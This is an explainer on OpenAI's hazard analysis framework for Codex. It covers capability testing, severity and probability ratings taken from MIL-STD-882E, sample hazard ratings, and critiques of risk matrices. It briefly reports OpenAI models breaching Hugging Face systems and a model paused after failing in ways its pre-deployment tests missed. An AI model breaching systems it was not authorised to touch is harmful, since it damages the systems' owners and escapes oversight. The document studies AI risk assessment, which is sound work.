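# The OpenAI hazard analysis framework for Codex and other code-generating language models

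## What Codex was and what a hazard analysis does

The Codex hazard analysis framework is a method for working out how a language model that writes code could cause harm, how serious each harm would be, and what the model's developer should do about it. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) developed it at OpenAI, which built Codex, and described it in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*. They took most of their methods from safety engineering, which is used to review the safety of aircraft, weapons and nuclear plants, and reworked the parts that did not fit a language model.

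### Codex and its users

A language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of writing and uses them to continue whatever text a user gives it (the prompt). Codex was a GPT language model that OpenAI trained further, or "fine-tuned", on public code from GitHub, the website where programmers store and share software. A programmer could describe a function in a comment and Codex would write the function. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex. The training data was 159 gigabytes of Python files, and the main model solved 28.8% of a set of short programming problems with one attempt at each.

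People used Codex through GitHub Copilot or an API. Copilot, which GitHub (2021) released as a technical preview on 29 June 2021, worked inside the code editor and suggested lines or whole functions as the programmer typed. The API, which OpenAI (2021) opened in private beta on 10 August, let other companies' software send prompts to the model and receive its output. By May 2022, OpenAI (2022) counted 70 applications running on Codex. Copilot had tens of thousands of users by then, and in some programming languages it was suggesting about 35% of their code.

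OpenAI deprecated these models in March 2023 and reused the name in 2025 for a coding agent, a system that carries out software tasks by itself. The agent is a separate product and runs on far stronger models. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them, GPT-5.3-Codex, was the first OpenAI model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on the company's internal risk scale.

Codex, a code-completion tool, needed a risk assessment partly because its output could act directly on other software. OpenAI presented this as a selling point in its launch announcement, where it wrote that GPT-3, its earlier text model, could affect the world only through the mind of a reader, whereas Codex produced working code that could drive any software with an API. This is also a safety problem, because a faulty line of code can end up running in a live system without anyone having read it closely. Khlaaf and colleagues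 add that people could misuse such a model, and that it could speed up technical fields that are dangerous in themselves. OpenAI also planned to review applications and widen access in increments, so it needed some basis for deciding which uses to allow.

### Two papers, a year apart

OpenAI published the hazard analysis in two parts. In July 2021, Chen and colleagues gave the findings in Section 7 of their paper, under headings such as over-reliance, misalignment and security. That section is a prose summary that doesn't grade severity or probability or explain how the analysts arrived at their list. The team hoped that some of the findings would apply to other code generators, and that publishing them would encourage a norm of detailed impact analysis in major machine learning projects. In an appendix, they sketched their tests of the model's abilities and promised the rest in "a forthcoming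 paper".

"A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models", published by Khlaaf and colleagues on 25 July 2022, contains the full set of tests, the rating tables and three worked examples. Programmers had by then been using Copilot for more than a year, and during that time outsiders had no way to check how OpenAI graded the risks. Even after publication they could check only a sample, because the paper omits the complete list of hazards for lack of space.

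The two papers also describe slightly different models. Chen and colleagues based their findings on research models trained on Python, and noted that Copilot and the API ran on descendants of these. Khlaaf and colleagues used the API as their reference point and described a model that also wrote JavaScript, TypeScript and Ruby. A measurement in one paper therefore does not necessarily apply to the model in the other.

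Heidy Khlaaf, Pamela Mishkin, Joshua Achiam, Gretchen Krueger and Miles Brundage wrote the 2022 paper, with Khlaaf and Mishkin as primary authors. All five had also co-written the 2021 paper. Khlaaf came from outside machine learning. She had a doctorate in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software meets its specification, and had led safety audits of systems ranging from drones to large nuclear power plants, according to the AI Now Institute, the policy research nonprofit where she now works. She was a senior systems safety engineer at OpenAI only from late 2020 to mid-2021, according to an interview on the institute's site, so the method was published about a year after she left.

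The AI Now Institute, which employs Khlaaf as its chief scientist, describes the framework in her biography as "a de facto methodology used across AI labs" but names no labs. That description seems at odds with her complaint, which the institute quotes elsewhere, that AI companies often ignore established safety protocols from other industries. Both could be true if the labs adopted the capability testing but little of the safety engineering.

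### The vocabulary, with a lift as the example

On each floor served by a passenger lift, the landing door should stay locked unless the car is there. A worn lock is a *hazard*, a condition that can lead the system to cause harm, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. If someone opens the door and steps into an empty shaft, safety engineers call the event a *mishap* and the resulting injury or death the *loss*.

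*Severity* is how bad the harm would be, and *probability* is how likely the hazard is to turn into the event. *Risk* combines the two. A worn door lock and a flickering ceiling light may be equally common in old lifts, but people would repair the lock first because it could let someone fall down the shaft, which is among the most severe harms.

A *hazard control* is any measure that removes the hazard or reduces its risk. The building's owner could fit a second lock, install an electrical contact that stops the car whenever a landing door is open, or hang up a warning sign. Each of these leaves some risk, because the second lock can wear out too, and a mechanic may bypass the contact during a repair and forget to reconnect it. The risk that remains after the controls are in place is the *residual risk*, and somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable.

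The same terms mostly apply to Codex. A tendency to suggest insecure code is a hazard, and the theft of someone's private data from a program written with that code is a loss. But the US military's system safety standard defines a mishap as unintentional, while much of the worry about Codex concerns people who would use it to do harm on purpose. The standard also covers only death, injury, illness, and damage to property or the environment, and a model can discriminate or mislead people without causing any of these. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore wrote their own definitions of four kinds of loss and their own severity categories for them.

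They also considered how a harm is distributed when it could fall mostly on one group. If the lift's emergency button is too high to reach from a wheelchair, for example, the average passenger is hardly less safe, but wheelchair users are in danger every time they ride.

### The military standard behind the method

This kind of risk analysis began with weapons, and *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which Khlaaf co-wrote, traces the first frameworks to US nuclear researchers at the height of the Cold War. The Codex analysis draws on the US Department of Defense's standard practice for system safety, *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (May 2012). Khlaaf and colleagues cite it as the basis for their probability levels and as an example of the standard severity definitions they had to extend.

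The process in that edition has eight elements. A team first documents its approach. It then identifies hazards by examining the hardware and software, the system's intended users and operating conditions, and accident records from similar systems. It assesses the risk of each hazard, lists ways to reduce that risk, and carries out some of them. It then verifies the reduction, obtains formal acceptance of the remaining risk, and keeps tracking hazards for as long as the system is in service.

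Verification means confirming both that a measure is in place and that it works. For the lift, an inspector would have to check that the electrical contact is there and that it stops the car. The measures also have an order of preference. Engineers should first try to design the hazard out, and the weakest measures, such as training or a notice on a faulty landing door, come last. For the two worst severity categories, the Department of Defense advises against relying on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment alone.

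Before a program exposes anyone to a known risk, a designated authority must accept that risk. If the risk falls in the two higher of the four levels, a representative of the users must formally agree first. If accident reports later show that a hazard is worse than the team had thought, the authority must accept the revised risk again.

Gill (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference briefing on the changes, compared the 2012 edition's eight elements with those of the previous edition and found the fundamentals unchanged. The terms for risk did change. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882D System Safety* (2000) required programs to report "residual mishap risk" to the appropriate authority for acceptance. According to a briefing in the conference archive of NDIA, the US defense industry association, the 2012 edition replaced the term "residual risk" with three others: initial risk (the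 first assessment), event risk (the risk during a particular test or deployment) and target risk (the level the program manager plans to reach). Khlaaf and colleagues cite the 2012 edition but keep the older term, which is still the usual one in safety engineering.

The standard was amended in September 2023, according to GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). Slides in the NDIA archive show that a Defense Department working group was later considering whether to revise it, adopt a civilian standard or cancel it.

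OpenAI's framework follows the military sequence closely until risk acceptance, which is less developed. The management of the company that builds and sells the model decides which risks to accept, and no users' representative has to agree. Khlaaf and colleagues do not report who at OpenAI accepted which risks before Codex was released.

### Why the authors measured the model first

An engineer who analyses the hazards of a lift already knows a great deal about it. The car has a rated load, the cable's maker knows the weight at which it snaps, and the ways lifts fail are familiar after well over a century of failures. Hazard analysis depends so completely on this kind of knowledge that textbooks hardly need to mention it.

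Most of the information a hazard analysis needs was missing for Codex. The model's abilities came from its training data rather than from a fixed list of functions designed by OpenAI, and nobody had a complete inventory of them. Its failures were also hard to predict. Khlaaf and colleagues found that a single word in the prompt often determined whether the answer was correct. Existing tests were little help because they mostly covered small, tightly specified problems and did not cover safety.

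So the authors measured Codex's capability before they assessed its risks. They concede that this order "may seem counter-intuitive", but it follows from how the ratings work. An analyst cannot estimate how likely Codex is to help a hostile group build a weapons system without some idea of whether it can write that kind of software. Testing Codex this way is like loading a lift with sandbags until something breaks because there are no drawings from which to calculate its limit.

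The weakness of this solution is that if the tests miss an ability or a way of failing, the analysts will underrate every hazard that depends on it or leave the hazard off the list. OpenAI's experience suggests that this is a real danger. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which OpenAI published a few months before the framework, reported that misuse through the company's API often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. The problem has persisted. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long-running tasks after it failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured.

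### Scope, team and procedure

The framework covers what Khlaaf and colleagues call code synthesis models, which are language models trained specifically to generate code. It excludes general models that picked up some programming from mixed text, although Khlaaf and colleagues admit that the line between the two is not sharp. They look mainly at generative use, where the model writes something new, rather than uses such as classification. Their worked case is an API that returns the model's output to whoever sent the prompt. Their analysis is broad and resembles a preliminary "system hazard analysis", which examines a system as a whole. It treats areas such as law or economics roughly as an aircraft engineer would treat the fuel system and the landing gear.

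Because of that breadth, they write that a risk assessment needs a multidisciplinary team with backgrounds in safety, policy, security, engineering and law. A software engineer could easily miss that generated code might fall under export controls, and a lawyer is unlikely to spot a memory error. The list does not include the people whom the system might harm. One control they recommend is for developers to open channels where users and others affected can raise concerns, but this involves those people only once the product exists. The work is also slow, because both the capability tests and the risk assessment need a human expert to interpret and classify the model's output by hand, which Khlaaf (2022) names as a limitation in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

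With the system and its users fixed, the procedure runs as follows:

1. **Measure what the model can do.** The team gives the model specifications (statements of what a program should do) of increasing difficulty and records where it succeeds and how it fails.
2. **List the hazards and rate them.** The team searches six broad areas, from applications of the model to its economic and environmental impacts, and notes what could trigger each hazard and what would follow. Each hazard gets a severity category from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and a probability level from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The pair, for example 2B, is the hazard risk index, and a table gives the decision that each index requires.
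3. **Choose controls and check them.** The team selects measures against each hazard, estimates the new index, and verifies that the measures work. It goes on testing the model for as long as the product is in use, because a more capable version can make the old ratings wrong.

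## Step one: measuring what the model can do

Khlaaf and colleagues wanted to know how hard a programming request Codex could handle, so they graded the requests by difficulty. Software engineers more often measure the code itself, and the team considered two of the usual measures but rejected both.

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a program. A function with no branches scores 1, and each simple "if" adds 1. The score helps predict bugs, because programmers make more mistakes in code with many branches. But it is a poor guide to ability, since two competent programmers can solve the same task with different numbers of branches. Algorithmic complexity describes how a program's running time grows with the size of its input. It is also a poor guide to ability by itself, because even the best possible program for a hard problem may be slow.

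Both measures cover only the output, which people can't judge without a specification to compare it with. Khlaaf and colleagues turned instead to formal specification, where researchers write requirements in a mathematical language and have long studied what makes them demanding. Everyday programmers rarely write such specifications, and the languages Codex produced are hard to verify formally, so the team applied the attributes that make a formal specification complex to prompts in ordinary English.

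### High-level and low-level specifications

For a program that calculates library fines, a high-level specification might be "Borrowers should be able to see what they owe on overdue books." A low-level one might be "Write a function that takes a due date and a return date and returns 20 pence for each day late, up to £10."

The low-level version leaves only one short function to write, while the high-level version does not specify where the library keeps its loan records, whether fines build up on days it is closed, or how borrowers prove who they are. A model given only the high-level version has to resolve these questions itself to produce a working program. Khlaaf and colleagues assumed a user who writes requirements well, because they wanted to find the limit of what Codex could do. They considered inexperienced users later, in the hazard analysis.

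OpenAI's accounts of how well Codex handled high-level requests are not quite consistent. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues credit it with "preliminary capabilities to consistently solve for high-level specifications", but in the main text they write that it struggled as specifications became longer and more high-level. The framework grades prompts partly by their abstraction, but a year later Khlaaf and colleagues reported that, within a single module, success depended mostly on how much similar code the training data contained, and much less on how abstract the prompt was.

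### The attributes and Codex's results

*Variable interdependencies* arise when a program has to track several values that affect one another, as in "Given a price, a quantity, a discount and a tax rate, return the total, taking off the discount before adding tax." Codex gave encouraging results with two or three related variables. With four or more, it had trouble working out how they related to the intended result, especially when the prompt was unusual, and even when the prompt was short and fairly detailed.

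*Temporal reasoning* concerns what happens as a program runs. A safety property requires that a bad state never occur ("never divide by zero"). A liveness property requires that the program make progress towards a goal ("keep asking until the user enters a valid date, then continue"). Codex did fairly well on short, narrow prompts of both kinds and on common exercises. It produced wrong code or none at all on more complex and unusual prompts, even when they spelled out some of the design.

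*Concurrency* means that several processes run at the same time, as in "Let two cash machines draw on one account without overdrawing it." If both machines read a balance of £100 before either subtracts anything, each can pay out £100. The program needs atomicity, so that checking the balance and subtracting from it happen as one indivisible step, and synchronization, so that processes wait for each other when necessary. It may also need fairness, which means that no process waits forever for its turn. Codex did worst on this attribute and never produced a correct solution that required fairness, atomicity or synchronization, however detailed the specification was.

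*Nondeterminism* means that the same input can lead to different outputs, as in the task "Return a random whole number from 1 to 6." Codex handled small tasks like this well. When asked to build machine learning models, it often got the unusual parts wrong but wrote enough of the routine code that a user could easily correct the rest. The team noted that this could help people build such models faster.

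*Hyperproperties* are requirements that an engineer can check only by comparing several runs of a program. The main example is noninterference, which means that users without access to secret data see exactly what they would have seen if that data had never been entered. A prompt might be "Show all staff the holiday calendar, and let nothing in it depend on anyone's medical records." Some programs have to break this rule a little. A password checker reveals something with every rejected guess, so weaker policies limit how much information may leak. Khlaaf and colleagues found it hard even to devise a suitable prompt. They inferred from Codex's other failures that it lacked the building blocks for such code, but did not measure this directly.

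*Choosing a program's architecture* means deciding how to divide the work into functions and modules, as a request like "Build a booking system for a dental practice" requires. Codex worked best when the solution fit into one function or module and struggled when it had to span several. It could not handle the requirements for a whole aircraft system. It sometimes wrote small helper functions that fetch a stored value, which the team thought might be an early sign of greater ability.

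Some of these failures may have had more to do with the training data than with reasoning. Programmers usually write cryptography and heavily concurrent software in languages such as C and C++, which were not among the main languages in Codex's training. Codex's answers also depended so much on the wording of comments, the names of functions and the surrounding code that Khlaaf and colleagues doubted that anyone could be certain it had mastered an attribute.

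### Two worked examples

Chen and colleagues describe a failure in which they asked Codex for a function called "do_work" that takes four numbers, x, y, z and w. The function should add 3 to y, subtract 4 from both x and w, and return the product of all four. Codex calculated y + 3 and x − 4 but never subtracted anything from w. It then returned z multiplied by the unchanged w, ignoring the two values it had calculated.

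With x = 5, y = 1, z = 2 and w = 6, the correct answer is 1 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 16, but Codex's function returns 2 × 6 = 12. The code runs without an error, and its first two lines are right, so a hurried reader could easily accept it.

The other example is a test of how quickly performance falls as instructions get longer. Chen and colleagues wrote 13 simple instructions for changing a piece of text, such as "convert the string to lowercase", and paired each with a line of code that does it. They could then join instructions to make a prompt of any length, and join the matching lines of code to get the correct answer. Each added instruction cut Codex's pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three.

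If *p* is the pass rate for one instruction and each added instruction lowers it by a factor of *r*, the pass rate for *n* instructions is about *p* / *r*ⁿ⁻¹. Chen and colleagues show the actual rates only in a graph, so the table below starts from an invented pass rate of 80% for one instruction.

| Instructions in the prompt | Pass rate if each addition divides it by 2 | Pass rate if each addition divides it by 3 |
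|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 40% | 27% |
| 3 | 20% | 9% |
| 4 | 10% | 3% |
| 5 | 5% | 1% |

Chen and colleagues point out that a human programmer who can carry out two of these instructions in a row can normally carry out ten. Codex's errors multiplied as the sequences grew longer. Real software has far more than five steps, so this test is more useful to a hazard analyst than a single score on short problems.

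The test has a small flaw. For the instruction to remove every third character, the official answer deletes the first, fourth and seventh characters, because the code starts counting at zero. It turns "abcdef" into "bcef", but most people would expect "abde", so a model that followed the ordinary meaning of the instruction would fail. If the team picked instructions at random, though, this one would appear in only about a third of the five-instruction prompts, far too few to explain the fall in performance.

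### How far the results can be trusted

Chen and colleagues list all 13 instructions in the chained-instruction test with their code, so anyone can rebuild the test. They also released the 164 short problems behind Codex's headline score, with an average of 7.7 automatic checks per problem. The attribute tests cannot be repeated from the 2022 paper, which does not give the prompts, how many there were, how often Codex passed or how the experts decided what counted as a pass. It describes the results only in phrases such as "encouraging" and "struggles".

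Codex's measured ability depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. Its score on the short problems rose from 28.8% to 70.2% when Chen and colleagues allowed 100 attempts at each instead of one and counted a problem as solved if any of them worked. Khlaaf and colleagues don't report how many attempts Codex had at each attribute, so "struggles" could mean that it failed half the time or that it failed fifty times in a row. The difference matters because the team used these results to estimate how probable each hazard was, and a person trying to write harmful software can keep asking.

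The team had a good reason to rely on experts instead of automating the scoring, though. An automatic test runs the program and checks its output, but a program with a race condition may give the right answer a thousand times before the timing goes wrong. A leak of secret information may never show up in any run. Somebody who understands the code has to read it or prove something about it. Still, the team could have published the prompts and the counts. They also set out to measure Codex against human ability, but the paper reports no results from human programmers on the same prompts.

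An analyst using the method today should fix the prompts and the number of attempts in advance, and include both familiar and unusual prompts. At least two experts should score the answers separately, and the analyst should publish the pass rate for each attribute.

### What newer models can do

Codex's results are badly out of date. Codex had trouble with problems involving four related variables. In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude produced the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The work took 11 days and involved 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab whose members helped build the platform Claude used.

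The proof is less informative about architecture. People built the platform that tracked how the theorems depended on one another, and Anthropic notes that the main steps closely followed Andrew Wiles's original proof. So a team of AI agents can keep an enormous structure consistent when the outline already exists. Designing a booking system from a one-sentence description is a different task, because the requirements are vague and no proof checker can verify that the model has understood them.

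The evidence on security is stronger. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in work done with a company called Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to EconoTimes, in *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show only that 239 test programs cannot crash or misuse memory on inputs under 64 megabytes, using a mathematical model of a particular processor and operating system.

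The proofs establish what the Codex tests would call a safety property, because they rule out a bad state. Codex could manage only simple cases such as avoiding division by zero, so this is a very large advance. But the proofs do not establish noninterference, so a program that never crashes could still show one user another user's medical records. The test programs were also single-threaded, so the result does not cover concurrency.

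The evidence on concurrency is thinner. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Cherny asked the model Opus 5.5 to describe an existing piece of Anthropic's software in formal languages, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions. Codex had never managed to write correct concurrent code. However, this is one user's report about repairing existing code, and it does not show how many race conditions the model missed or how well it would write a concurrent program from scratch.

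Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a software verification company, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes deciding what to prove. This supports Khlaaf and colleagues' decision to concentrate on specifications, although models are getting better at writing those too. In a May 2026 study summarised by ScienceToStartup, Claude wrote "arguably valid" formal specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a benchmark called CLEVER. The benchmark's own stricter scoring also accepted Claude's specifications for 81.3% of the error-free problems.

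### Whether other laboratories adopted the method

AI labs commonly test a model's abilities and then decide on safeguards, which fits the AI Now Institute's claim that they use the framework as a de facto standard. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists several features that the labs' policies share, including efforts to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing, a schedule for evaluations, and conditions for halting development. These similarities don't show whether the labs got the idea from the Codex work. OpenAI's later documents are the natural place to look for evidence of that.

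OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) resembles the Codex method in some ways. OpenAI measures what a model can do before releasing it and chooses safeguards accordingly. A group drawn from across the company recommends the safeguards, and management approves or rejects them.

But the Preparedness Framework starts from the harm. It focuses on dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to them: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", instead of the grid of severity and probability. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them even during development. Code that discriminates against a minority, one of the main concerns in the Codex analysis,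 would be far less severe than the harms this framework covers. OpenAI notes that its wider safety work covers smaller harms.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and the company tightened its monitoring and security in response. Experts still have to interpret the results, as they did with Codex. A model can reach Critical by producing working attacks on previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels". After OpenAI's models breached systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, an expert told Fortune (2026) that it was unclear whether their attacks would qualify.

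OpenAI's November 2026 document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, is organised by stages in a model's life. OpenAI contains the model in sandboxes during research, tests its alignment before staff use it, and guards against misuse and misalignment after release. Khlaaf and colleagues also wanted testing to continue throughout a product's life and treated alignment as a source of hazards. However, their analysis extended to export controls, copyright, lost jobs and environmental damage, none of which has a section in the newer document.

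When OpenAI credits outside influences, it names other sources. The *Preparedness Framework* acknowledges Anthropic's safety policy for the format of its reports and Meta's for some of its criteria. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) refers to risk-management standards such as ISO 42001. The closest link to the Codex method is in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), which says the company hopes to adopt safety cases, the structured arguments that aviation and nuclear engineers use to show that a system is safe enough. Khlaaf came from that tradition, but OpenAI could have taken the idea directly from those industries. The institute's claim is therefore plausible only for capability testing in general. At least for the severe risks that these documents cover, OpenAI sorts models by thresholds and stages instead of rating individual hazards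 as the Codex team did.

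## Step two: listing hazards and rating them

After testing Codex, Khlaaf and colleagues recorded each hazard in one row of a table, with its rating and controls. The paper includes three simplified sample rows.

### Six places to look for hazards

The team searched six areas, which it called hazard sources:

- *Applications* are the things people use the model for, such as health care, hiring, government services, targeted advertising and safety-critical systems.
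- *Alignment* concerns whether the model does what its user intends. One hazard is code that looks right but does not do the job, which could hold back novices who are trying to learn.
- *System design and implementation* takes in the interface, the documentation and the data. An interface might make users overconfident in the model, for example.
- *Regulatory and legal oversight* includes copyright, privacy and export control. Foreign-made products can fall under US export rules if at least 25% of their content is controlled US technology, and the team thought that use of Codex might be affected.
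- *Defense and security* is the one source for which the paper gives no examples.
- *Economic and environmental impacts* range from lost jobs to the energy the model uses. The team noted that front-end developers are a relatively diverse group, so a model that mainly affected their work could worsen inequality within the profession.

The sources overlap. The team discusses insecure code under applications rather than under defense and security. It discusses the model copying a programmer's bugs under alignment, although the harm it describes is a security breach. If a different specialist takes each source, two of them may rate the same hazard differently, or each may assume the other has covered it.

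### Four losses and four grades of severity

The team defined four kinds of loss. *Direct harm* (L1) covers physical and psychological injury, damage to property or the environment, denial of important services, violations of human rights and the erosion of democratic structures. *Incitement, manipulation or radicalization* (L2) occurs when the model's output is a significant cause of someone harming themselves or others, or joining an extremist group. *Discriminatory harm* (L3) occurs when the output helps perpetuate systemic harm to a group, for instance when managers use it to screen loan applicants and can't see that it is biased. *Causing consequential error* (L4) covers false beliefs and faulty premises that make people's lives worse. Misinformation counts only if it does harm, so a wrong answer about who a celebrity is dating is not a loss.

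The severity categories combine these losses with the definitions in MIL-STD-882E, the 2012 military standard:

| Category | Khlaaf and colleagues | MIL-STD-882E (Department of Defense) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, direct harm, loss of the system, or irreversible significant environmental damage | Death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more |
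| 2, Critical | Permanent partial disability; injuries, incitement, manipulation, radicalization or discrimination that may put several people in hospital; consequential error affecting many people; or reversible significant environmental damage | Permanent partial disability, injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million |
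| 3, Major ("Marginal" in the standard) | Injury or consequential error affecting a few people, or reversible moderate environmental damage | Injury or illness costing at least one working day, reversible moderate environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million |
| 4, Minor ("Negligible" in the standard) | Injury or consequential error with no long-term harm, or minimal environmental damage | Injury or illness costing no working days, minimal environmental damage, or a loss under $100,000 |

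The team added incitement, manipulation, radicalization, discrimination and consequential error, and dropped the dollar thresholds. Without those thresholds, purely financial harm is harder to grade. If faulty code cost a bank $20 million and hurt nobody, the military scale would put the loss in category 1. On the Codex scale, the category would depend on whether the analyst called the loss direct harm or an error, and on how many people it affected.

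Some of the new wording doesn't work if taken literally. Category 1 includes "direct harm" without qualification, and L1 includes emotional injury, so a generated comment that upset one reader would be rated as severe as a death. The team clearly did not read it that way, because it put breaches of users' security and privacy in category 2. Discrimination seems to count in category 2 only if it may put people in hospital, yet the team put software that misgenders people there. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) replaced the hospitalization condition with "mental or physical harm" and restored financial loss without dollar figures, but left "direct harm" in category 1.

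### Five levels of probability and a decision table

The probability levels run from A (frequent) through B (probable), C (occasional) and D (remote) to E (improbable). The Department of Defense gives sample numbers for them in an appendix to MIL-STD-882E. Level A is a probability of at least 1 in 10, B at least 1 in 100, C at least 1 in 1,000, D at least 1 in a million, and E anything lower. One level D event can therefore be almost a thousand times as likely as another. Khlaaf and colleagues do not print the numbers they used.

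The standard also has a level F, "eliminated", for hazards that no longer exist, but the Codex scale stops at E. Training and warnings cannot move a hazard to F.

The table below gives the decision for each index. The right-hand column adds the risk level that MIL-STD-882E assigns to the same indexes.

| Hazard risk index | Decision in the Codex analysis | Level in MIL-STD-882E |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B, 3A | Unacceptable; stop operations and rectify immediately | High, except 3A (Serious) |
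| 1D, 2C, 2D, 3B, 3C | Undesirable; upper-management decision to accept or reject risk | Serious, except 2D and 3C (Medium) |
| 1E, 2E, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B | Acceptable with management review | Medium |
| 4C, 4D, 4E | Acceptable without review | Low |

Khlaaf and colleagues cite the 2012 standard, but their decision table groups the indexes exactly as a sample table does in an older edition, MIL-STD-882C, the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993). The other sample table in that edition, which ranks the 20 indexes from 1 to 20, groups them as the 2012 standard does. The Codex table is slightly stricter than the 2012 standard, placing 3A, 2D and 3C one step higher. None of the published Codex hazards has one of those three indexes, so the choice of edition did not affect their ratings.

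A bigger change is that the seller's own management decides whether to accept an "undesirable" risk. In the 1993 example, the "managing activity", usually the government body buying the system, made that decision.

### The three published ratings

| Hazard | Index before controls | Index after controls |
|---|---|---|
| Codex helps hostile states or groups build weapons or aerospace systems | 1E: acceptable with management review | 3E: acceptable with management review |
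| Codex writes biased code | 2B: unacceptable | 2C: undesirable, upper management decides |
| Codex adds more bugs when the user's code already has some | 2B: unacceptable | 2C: undesirable, upper management decides |

Khlaaf and colleagues rated the weapons hazard catastrophic because it could kill soldiers and civilians. They rated it improbable because Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks. They proposed two controls, rate limits, which cap how much a user can ask of the model, and limits on how many helper functions the model writes.

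The team expected these controls to lower the severity from 1 to 3, which is odd. Rate limits might stop a hostile group from finishing its software, but they would not make a finished weapon less deadly. One would expect the probability to fall instead, but it was already at the lowest level. Perhaps the team thought that a model with fewer helper functions could contribute only to simpler and less destructive systems. It gives no such argument, and without one the rating should have stayed at 1E, though the decision would have been the same.

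The difference in severity would matter if the probability rose. The only reason the team gives for "improbable" is Codex's limited ability, and newer models are far more capable. If analysts now raised the probability to "remote", the index would be 1D and upper management would have to decide whether to accept the risk. At "occasional", it would be 1C and the company would have to stop operations. But if the analysts also accepted the unexplained cut in severity, 1D would become 3D, which is acceptable with review, and 1C would become 3C, which management could choose to accept.

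Better coding ability alone does not show that D or C is the right level. Building a weapon also takes materials, hardware, testing and people who want to build it. The analysts would need evidence about all of these, and none of these factors appears in the original rating.

The bias hazard arises when someone uses Codex to write software that sorts people by gender, race or another sensitive characteristic. The team's example is an application that misgenders people because its code assumes there are only two genders. The proposed controls include usage policies, blocked completions, documentation and more careful selection of training data.

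The bug hazard arises when a programmer using Copilot enters code with a mistake in it and the model adds more defects. The resulting program could expose its users' private data. For this hazard, the team proposed security-analysis tools, training the model to block malicious suggestions, and documentation.

In both cases the team expected the controls to lower the probability by one level, roughly a tenfold reduction on the military standard's sample numbers. This changes the decision from "stop operations" to "upper management decides", though the paper does not report a decision by upper management. The two 2C ratings are forecasts, because Khlaaf and colleagues had not measured the reduction. They write that how far the controls lower the index is "still an open question".

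The two hazards have the same index. The team noted that the distribution of harm was a critical consideration for bias, but the index does not account for it. The 1993 standard offered a partial solution, which the Codex team did not adopt. Analysts could separate hazards with the same index by their "risk impact", including social and political effects.

### Whether anyone can estimate the probabilities

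A probability is hard to interpret unless the analyst says what it covers. MIL-STD-882E has separate definitions of its probability levels for a single item and for a fleet. The Department of Defense tells analysts to define the fleet's size and suggests measures of exposure, such as flight hours or miles driven. Khlaaf and colleagues don't specify a number of users or a period of time.

Suppose a hypothetical coding assistant has a 1 in 100,000 chance per user per year of causing a serious data breach, and one user's breach does not affect another's chances. If *p* is the chance for one user, the chance of at least one breach among *n* users in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table uses the military standard's sample numbers, with the breach in severity category 2.

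| Users | Chance of at least one breach in a year | Index | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 2D | Undesirable |
| 1,000 | just under 1% | 2C | Undesirable |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 2B | Unacceptable |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 2A | Unacceptable |

With a million users, the company should expect about ten breaches a year, although each user could reasonably regard a breach as remote. The starting level also affects what a control can achieve. If the bug hazard were "frequent" across all of Copilot's users, a control that lowered its likelihood by one level would only move it from 2A to 2B, which is still unacceptable.

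Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raises a more basic objection in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*. She argues that nobody can predict likelihood accurately for a new system. Records of past failures describe older designs, and people usually build a new system because the old ones are no longer good enough. Even if the design stays the same, its users and surroundings change. People are also poor at judging likelihood. If they can't easily think of a way for something to happen, they tend to assume it won't.

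Her main example is the official risk assessment for an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter. It rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, the same 1E the Codex team gave to the weapons hazard. The rating relied on duplicate hardware and rigorous software development. Duplicate hardware protects against parts wearing out, but not against a design error, which is present in every copy. Leveson and her collaborators applied STPA, her own method, which looks for ways a system can become unsafe even when every part works as designed. They found realistic and fairly likely ways for all the failures the official assessment had dismissed as improbable to happen.

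In another case, a naval vessel went into service based on its official assessment and collided with a nuclear submarine within two months. According to Leveson, the accident resembled a scenario that STPA had identified and the programme had ignored. She calls this kind of evidence anecdotal, and she developed STPA, the method she is comparing with the matrix. But she also knows of no scientific evaluation of how accurate risk matrices are.

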